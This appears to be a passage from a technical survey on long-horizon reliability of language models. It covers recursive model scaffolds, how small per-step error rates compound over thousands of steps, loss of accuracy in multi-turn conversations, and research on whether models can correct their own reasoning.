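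The method can also help with long reasoning about short prompts. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems with many dependent steps, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as a recursive model, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With instructions on how to divide the work, the recursive model reached 65.6% overall and 32.0% in mathematics. The instructions were for the root to leave the mathematics to the called models and to have every intermediate answer checked before using it in a later step. Similar instructions lowered GPT-5.2's score to 28.6% when it had to do everything in a single chain of thought.

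### When recursion makes results worse

In March 2026, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests, OOLONG and finding a single hidden fact, with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It also tested a recursion depth of 2.

| Method | Hidden fact, DeepSeek | Hidden fact, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
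| Depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| Depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

On its own, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to find the hidden fact, compared with 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2. In one failed run, it was asked which "special magic numbers" the text mentioned and answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which had nothing to do with the text. In another, it spent twelve minutes labeling, counting and re-checking its work, then answered in the wrong format.

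These results come from a single run of 20 questions per condition. DeepSeek's drop on OOLONG from depth 1 to depth 2 amounts to less than two questions. Its score of zero without recursion is misleading, because Wang found the model had worked out answers but had not put them in the required form. The slowdown and the six-question drop on the easy search task are harder to dismiss. Wang's OOLONG prompts had at most 65,536 tokens, so the experiment mostly tested recursion on inputs a model can handle without it.

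Software problems can also spoil a comparison. In *$\pi^2$ (2026)*, a paper about training models to reason over long texts, more than half of the results with the public recursive software were incomplete because a context overflowed, which the method is meant to prevent.

### What the calls add to the code

Unlike an ordinary model, a recursive language model works on the prompt through code and can call other models. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, tests which of these two differences brings the gain. With GPT-5 as the root, removing the calls raised the score on code repositories from 59.5 to 65.2 and on BrowseComp+ from 86.0 to 89.7, but lowered it on OOLONG from 53.0 to 50.5. Qwen3-Coder did worse without calls on all three, by 6.0, 0.8 and 6.6 points respectively.

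The Apple researchers think the choice among possible programs matters more than recursion. Their method runs a task eight times and keeps the runs that gave the most common answer. Among those, it prefers short runs in which the model reported high confidence. If a run has $L$ tokens and the model gives its confidence at step $t$ as $c_t$ percent, the score is

$$s = L\sum_t \log\frac{c_t}{100}$$

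The score is never positive, and the method picks the run whose score is closest to zero. Since the remaining runs share an answer, this last step should matter mainly when two answers tie for most common.

With GPT-5 and no calls to other models, the method's eight runs scored 74.1 on code repositories, 94.6 on BrowseComp+ and 60.7 on OOLONG, well above a single recursive run. The eight runs happen in parallel, so the user waits no longer, but they use far more computing. In a fairer comparison, between eight runs with calls and eight without, adding calls lowered the code repository score to 68.9 and the BrowseComp+ score to 92.4 but raised the OOLONG score to 65.5. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test OOLONG-Pairs, where Zhang and colleagues had found the largest benefit from recursion.

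A model can also call other models without relying on them. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), a paper on how agents divide up their work, reports that a model in the recursive scaffold often solved the task by writing ordinary Python code. When the researchers required every block of code to call another model, the model added dummy calls and still solved the task itself. The calls helped solve the task only after the researchers restricted what the model's code could do.

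Calls to other models seem to help most when each piece of text needs a judgment that code can't make. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) found support for this in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained a mid-sized open model in several scaffolds on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. On MRCR and GraphWalks, two tests from the previous section, a scaffold with code alone carried over well to longer inputs. A program that finds the right passage in a short text can also find it in a long one. On OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, where no simple program can label the questions, the model did better when it could also call other models.

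### What deep recursion can do in theory

Yang and colleagues, who proved that no way of managing a single running text does better than summaries, also proved that recursion can go further. In their version, a model can pause, hand a smaller problem to a fresh copy with an empty context, and continue with only the copy's answer. Let $n$ be the length of the input and $S(n)$ the largest context that any copy may use. The theorem holds for $S(n)\ge n$:

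$$\mathsf{TIME}\left(2^{O(S(n))}\right)\subseteq\mathsf{RM}\left(O(S(n)),\infty,\infty\right)$$

The left side is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in $S(n)$. The right side is the set that a recursive model can solve with contexts on the order of $S(n)$ tokens and no limit on how deep the recursion goes or how much the model writes in total.

The proof breaks a computation into questions about single steps. Suppose a simple computer writes symbols into numbered cells, and the model must find what is in cell 5 after step 1,000. That depends on a few facts about step 999, so the model calls a fresh copy of itself to find each one. Those copies make their own calls about step 998, and so on back to the start. Apart from the input, each copy needs only enough text to name a step and a cell. A number as large as $T$ has about $\log T$ digits, so a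 context of size $S$ is enough to refer to exponentially many steps.

Each context has to be at least as long as the input, so the theorem covers long computations but not prompts that exceed the window, which were the original reason for recursive language models. The depth may also have to grow exponentially, and copies may make the same query repeatedly unless the system saves the answers. The system also has to store the paused contexts. Like the earlier proofs, this one does not show that training would produce such a model.

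With a fixed depth, the recursion in Yang and colleagues' basic model is no more powerful than summarization. That model has no memory except its contexts, whereas a recursive language model also has a programming environment that can store large variables and run any program. The result therefore doesn't contradict the November paper in which Zhang and colleagues call depth 1 as expressive as greater depths.

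Yang and colleagues also tested recursion against summarization. They trained the same small model in three ways to reproduce the search for a winning move in Go on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than any in its training, the model got the whole search right 1.0% of the time when it wrote everything in one text, 5.6% when it could erase and summarize, and 38.5% with recursion.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a September follow-up, suggests a reason. The researchers trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. The recursive model had only the current subproblem in its context, while the other had all of its previous work. Both were nearly perfect on problems like those in training. When the written-out solution was 1.5 to 2 times longer than any in training, the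 recursive model got 99.6% right and the other 14.2%. At more than five times the length, the scores were 76.4% and 9.7%.

The model that saw everything could learn shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to appear in a useful place in the training examples. In longer problems, that number was missing or wrong. The recursive model never saw the surrounding text, so it had to learn the arithmetic. These were tiny models on artificial problems, but large models also do worse when irrelevant text surrounds a problem, and a fresh context removes that text.

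### Later systems

In the original method, a single root directs the whole job, so an early mistake can affect every later step. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (Mitra and Ulukus, August 2026) uses several roots in a row. Each new root gets the original problem, a short summary and the files earlier roots wrote, but not their full reasoning. In a counting task, the first root might list the events it found, the second correct the list, and the third count them.

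With GPT-5-mini, this raised accuracy on OOLONG's game transcripts from 14% to 38% and the average cost per task from $0.14 to $0.44. On RULER, where many questions only require finding information, accuracy rose from 87% to 92%. The comparison was with a single ordinary run, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the extra computation. A fresh root also does not always catch mistakes. Mitra and Ulukus warn that if the first root defines an event wrongly, later ones may keep the wrong definition.

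Better training has made recursion more efficient. In the November paper, Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-27B on easier, artificial tasks that imitate the inputs a model receives inside the scaffold. On eight difficult benchmarks, it scored 26.9% higher on average than Qwen3.8-27B in the same scaffold and used about half as many tokens.

Meanwhile, ordinary coding agents have caught up with recursive scaffolds on the tests that first set them apart. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, present a scaffold that uses the recursive method and adds lasting memory and direct messages between agents. They compared it with other coding agents running the same models:

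| Model and rival agent | OOLONG-Pairs, Prime Agent | OOLONG-Pairs, rival | OOLONG, Prime Agent | OOLONG, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 92.9 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 91.1 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| GLM-5.2, Pi | 87.4 | 55.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 |

Claude Code had scored 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs with Opus 4.1, but with Opus 5 it scored within a point of Prime Agent. The recursive scaffold still made a large difference for GLM-5.2, an open model running in an agent that its developer had not built for it. Karten and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small differences in the first two rows may be due to chance.

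## How errors build up over thousands of steps

An agent that works for days may take thousands of steps, and one bad step can spoil everything after it. An error rate that hardly matters in a short conversation can therefore cause a long job to fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models get when every step is easy.

### Keeping a running total

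When an agent fails to book a flight, it may have made a bad plan, lacked a fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure only the slips, so their prompt supplies the plan and the knowledge. It contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers, adds them to its running total and reports the result. If "apple" is 14 and "river" is −30, the totals after those two words are 14 and −16.

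With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models went more turns without a mistake than smaller ones from the same family, although the task requires no extra knowledge.

In another test, each model received all the words at once and gave only the final total. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

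| Model | Longest list |
|---|---|
| Models answering directly, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | 6 or fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 120 |
| Grok 4, with reasoning | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 432 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100. In theory, a model could add up a long list within its layers, because the additions can happen in parallel. The limit of six therefore reflects what these models had learned, so further training might raise it.

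### What a small error rate costs

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the model has even odds:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps. The second model would score less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, yet it could do tasks ten times as long. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" takes its title from this effect, in which progress can look slow on short tests while the feasible length of tasks grows quickly.

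The same formula turns the results for lists into error rates. GPT-5's 2,176 steps at 80% correspond to about one uncorrected error in 9,750 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's 432 steps correspond to about one in 1,940.

Small gaps in reliability still widen over long tasks in newer models. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computer tasks into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed a typical segment 88% of the time and the cheaper GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. After six segments, 47% of Claude's runs and 16% of GLM's were still free of failures.

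The arithmetic so far leaves out error correction. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps but repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, so the feasible length grows tenfold, from 69 steps to 693. In general, if $e$ is the error rate and $c$ is the share of errors repaired, the lasting error rate is $e(1-c)$. Raising $c$ from 90% to 99% reduces lasting errors as much as cutting $e$ to a tenth of its value, provided the checks don't introduce errors into correct steps.

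### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built error correction into every step of solving the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the software prompted a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It kept asking more copies until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

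If a single copy is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer wins by a margin of $k$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

At one error per 1,000 steps, a system without voting would have practically no chance of finishing. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The real system required a lead of three and made every move correctly.

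Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. If most copies give the same wrong answer to a step, more votes make that answer more certain to win. One of the million steps took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Their software threw out overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

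The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt included a correct strategy and each copy needed only a short description of the position. Majority voting barely helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it on the running total with a Gemma model. One difference is that the Gemma model's context contained its own earlier answers, while every copy in the Hanoi system started with a clean context.

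### Errors that lead to more errors

In the running-total task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. Wrong totals carrying forward can't explain the drop, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

That left two possible causes, the growing length of the text and the mistakes in it. To separate them, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history is fully correct, any drop in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any difference between histories with different shares of wrong answers must come from the errors, because the histories are the same length.

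Both causes lowered accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

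Larger models handled length better, but not errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all of them got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it.

Reasoning before answering kept earlier errors from causing later ones, at least in models trained to do it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Prompting ordinary models to think step by step did not have this effect. Training that rewards correct answers may have made the reasoning models less likely to continue a pattern of errors. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the model work on each turn afresh. The experiment did not test what happens when earlier reasoning stays in the context, as it does in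 Anthropic's newer models.

Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma models in early turns, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting older turns worked better, but this method suits the task because the latest total sums up everything before it.

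An outside correction can quickly fix an error that a model would otherwise carry forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a long list of records and number each one. After about 100 records, Serval added 10 to the number in the model's last answer. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each new message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

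Counting and addition are artificial tasks, so Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed agent runs. They judged that errors similar to self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about which step of a real task was wrong. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it has no better option, rather than because of self-conditioning.

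### The same steps in a longer task

The assumption that steps fail independently can be wrong even before the first mistake. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, this time with reasoning on, chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same problems continued to step 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens. With OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. An error rate measured on short tasks can therefore underestimate the rate on long ones.

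Differences between tasks can make the error rate seem to fall instead. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% error rate per step and the other half 1%. After 20 steps, the model is still on track in 12% of the hard tasks and 82% of the easy ones. Among the runs still on track, the average error rate has dropped from 5.5% to about 2.2%, though no task has become easier. This makes real agents' results harder to interpret. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time roughly fits how success declines on longer tasks. Later analyses found a rate that falls as the task goes on, but Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant rates could produce the same curve.

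The damage one error does also depends on the task. In the 10,664 runs of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell fastest on a cipher task, where a single wrong edit invalidates every later step. Length also affects the strongest models of autumn 2026. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 events was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The score declined much less when the model ran inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so the scaffold matters too.

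### Getting lost in conversation

Mistakes also enter the context when a model answers before it has all the information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, database queries, mathematics and other skills, and split each into pieces. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

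Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting the instructions across several messages lowered scores by 39% on average. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. In a smaller experiment, two models had the same problem even when the task was split over only two messages.

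The models had mostly become less reliable rather than less able. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The score near the top of the ten runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early, and keep building on it after the user had supplied the real details. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Reasoning can keep earlier arithmetic errors from misleading a model, but the model still lacks any facts the user has not yet given.

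When a final message restated all the user's requirements, with the early wrong answers still in the context, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It averaged 93.0 when it was given the full instruction at the start.

Models released since then have the same problem to a lesser degree. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5.

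Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were hurting their performance. They replayed finished conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks scored as right or wrong, this fixed 51% of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that involve calling software tools and fell by 13 points on programming, where earlier drafts are often worth keeping. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer differently the second time. The gains did not come from shortening the text, since replacements as long as the original replies worked just as well in a smaller sample.

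Users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models in conversations where the user adds details, revises them or switches to a related task. When the user only added details, GPT-5.5's score dropped from 99% to 96% on school mathematics but from 65% to 46% on searching documents. With two changes of each kind, its mathematics score fell to 80.5%. Of the three kinds of change, switching tasks lowered scores the most.

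The simulated users may account for part of the loss. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that they never correct a model's wrong guess, though many real people would. In that study, scores recovered substantially when another program rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75 to 100% of the gap on school mathematics in the open models tested, so the weakness is not built into language models. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may do better.

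## Whether a model can correct its reasoning without outside help

A model that corrects most of its own errors can get much further on a long task. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether models can do this using only their own judgment.

### Asking a model to criticize its own answer

The argument that models can correct themselves began with *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023). In their method, a model writes a draft, gives specific feedback on it when prompted, and uses that feedback to rewrite it. The same model does all three steps without extra training, and repeats the cycle up to four times. For example, if its draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ one by one, the model might comment that this is slow and switch to the formula $n(n+1)/2$.

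GPT-4 improved on every task, but by very different amounts:

| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentences that must contain up to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The conversation scores measure how often a judge preferred each version, while the mathematics score counts correct answers. Two weaker models also gained almost nothing in mathematics. When giving feedback on its own solutions, ChatGPT said everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points. A wrong step in a plausible solution is harder to spot than a missing word. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise found the most consistent gains on tasks whose results are easy to verify.

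Later in 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), argued that the reported gains in reasoning came from help that a model would not have in real use. Earlier studies had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. The model therefore got another try only when it was wrong, and it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help:

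| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no help | Stopping at the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its loss in mathematics was 13 questions. The GPT-3.5 results come from the full tests. Its 89.7% on common-sense questions is close to what guessing could have achieved, because the questions are multiple-choice with five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed among the remaining options each time it was wrong, two more tries would have fixed half of its errors and raised its score to about 88%.

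Huang and colleagues also found that some first drafts were poor because the first prompt was poor. In a version of the task with required concepts, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original request did. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When the first request included the full requirements, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

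Revision also needs to be compared with asking the model the same question several times. In another experiment, three copies of a model criticized one another's solutions over two rounds, writing nine answers in total. This method solved 83.0% of school mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model answers a fraction $a$ of questions correctly. When it revises, it repairs each wrong answer with probability $r$ and spoils each right answer with probability $f$. Its new accuracy is

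$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)r$$

The first term counts the right answers that the model keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers that it repairs. Revision helps only if the model repairs more answers than it spoils, which means $(1-a)r > af$. At 80% accuracy, $r$ must be more than four times $f$. At 95%, it must be more than nineteen times $f$, because there are so few wrong answers to repair.

If $r$ and $f$ stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves toward the level at which repairs and spoiled answers balance. Setting $a'=a$ gives that level:

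$$L=\frac{r}{r+f}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from $L$ by $1-r-f$. Two models that both start at 80% can therefore move in opposite directions:

| | $r=0.10,\ f=0.05$ | $r=0.40,\ f=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After one round | 0.78 | 0.864 |
| After two rounds | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| After three rounds | 0.749 | 0.923 |
| After many rounds | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The first model is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as it is to change a right answer to a wrong one, but its accuracy still falls because it starts with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

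Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived an equivalent formula and tested it on eight models. They measured the two rates in a single round, and the accuracy they predicted from them over five rounds closely matched the results. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the accuracy each model ended up at. The formula also explains why the early experiments looked so good. Stopping at the correct answer makes $f$ zero, and accuracy then tends toward 100% for any $r$ above zero.

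This test used older models, which saw only their latest answer in each round. In other settings the rates may change, for instance because a model fixes its easiest errors first. The rates also don't necessarily improve as models get stronger. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often came from setting up the problem incorrectly. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors within three rounds, while the DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, having corrected 20% of its errors.

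To repair an answer, a model has to notice the error and then fix it. If it notices half of its wrong answers and fixes 80% of those, $r$ is 0.40. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits $r$ this way, and splits $f$ into the chance of a false alarm and the chance that the resulting rewrite damages the answer. Noticing errors is often harder than fixing them, as ChatGPT's approving feedback suggests, but models can fail at both. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four small open models mostly failed to notice errors as they reasoned, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

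Whether revision helps also depends on the model's starting accuracy. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 open models, revision raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 17.4% to 43.0% on school mathematics, where the model had many wrong answers to correct. It lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. Qwen's accuracy rose to 86.0% when a separate rule chose which answers it should revise.

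### Training models to revise

If a model corrects itself poorly after ordinary training, further training might help. Google DeepMind tried this with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024). Its researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems and then look for a possible error in its solution. Before SCoRe training, this second look lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

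The researchers first had the model imitate examples of good revisions, with mixed results. The repair and spoil rates below are calculated from the researchers' figures, which are given as shares of all problems.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Imitating its own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
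| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same pairs, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training models to imitate examples of self-correction failed in two ways. A model trained only on successful corrections kept changing right answers, while one also trained on examples of right answers left alone stopped changing anything. Another problem was that the examples contained an earlier model's mistakes, and training changes which mistakes a model makes. In programming, imitation made a model much better at repairing another model's faulty programs, but its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own.

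Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the model practices on its own current mistakes. But when Kumar and colleagues simply rewarded a correct second answer, the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the model can earn more reward only by revising well. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

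$$R_2+\alpha(R_2-R_1)$$

With $\alpha=2$, say, repairing an error earns 3, keeping a right answer earns 1, and spoiling a right answer costs 2.

SCoRe's largest effect was on $f$, which fell from 30% to 2.3%, while $r$ rose only from 9.7% to 14.5%. If these rates stayed constant, accuracy under repeated revision would approach 86% instead of 24%. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, though, so later rounds might go less well. They did answer one of Huang's objections. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 for revisions before the vote raised it by 10.5 points.

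In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how R1's experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, learned from automatic rewards for correct answers in the required format. During training, its responses grew longer, its scores rose, and it began to reconsider what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". R1-Zero developed this habit with a reward only for the final result, whereas SCoRe had rewarded revision directly.

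Reasoning models like R1 correct themselves in the chain of thought before they answer, but they can still do badly when asked to revise afterward. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied the Self-Refine method to R1 on five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems, and its average score fell from 69% to 61%. The biggest drop was in a game where the player combines four numbers to make 24. R1 changed wrong answers to right ones on 5% of all the puzzles and right answers to wrong ones on 38%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73% to 70% on average across the five sets.

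Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the task, listing its variables and constraints, before solving it again. This raised R1's score to 72% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 51%. Huang's point about poor first prompts may apply here too, since asking for this restatement in the first prompt might have improved the first answer.

### Planting errors in a model's reasoning

Researchers test correction inside the chain of thought by planting an error there and letting the model continue. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed a detail, such as 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text. In one example, the error put a worker's overtime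 pay at 1.5 times the normal rate instead of 1.2. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected itself.

| Model | School mathematics, no planted error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
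| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |

R1 and QwQ were the only reasoning models in the test. QwQ's ability to recover depended heavily on style. It rarely started checking itself when it had to continue a solution that another model had begun.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which most of the nine open reasoning models tested nearly always recovered from disruptions to their reasoning. The researchers interrupted correct reasoning at five points with false statements, wrong steps, random characters or Wikipedia paragraphs, and sampled eight continuations each time. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with their own reasoning between one and the next. QwQ 32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued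 reasoning begun by a very small model, while the small model managed only 67% when it continued QwQ's reasoning.

Eight of the nine models wrote 9 to 32% more reasoning than they had originally when recovering from a wrong step, and all nine wrote at least 53% more when recovering from an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph.

Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. Normally, about 15% of the sentences in the models' reasoning expressed doubt about earlier ones. That share jumped after most interruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. In another test, von Recum and colleagues had a different model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its content. This removed much of the hedging, and when the original model continued, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 8%. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the planted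 errors did. The lack of doubt may be the reason, but as with QwQ in the earlier test, the unfamiliar style might itself do harm.

Models without this training often have the knowledge to correct an error but don't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 such models the same error in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. If the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would object. If the same statement stood in its own reply, it often just stopped there. Tsui measures this blind spot as

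$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

The average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's error reduced it by 89.3% without any training. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

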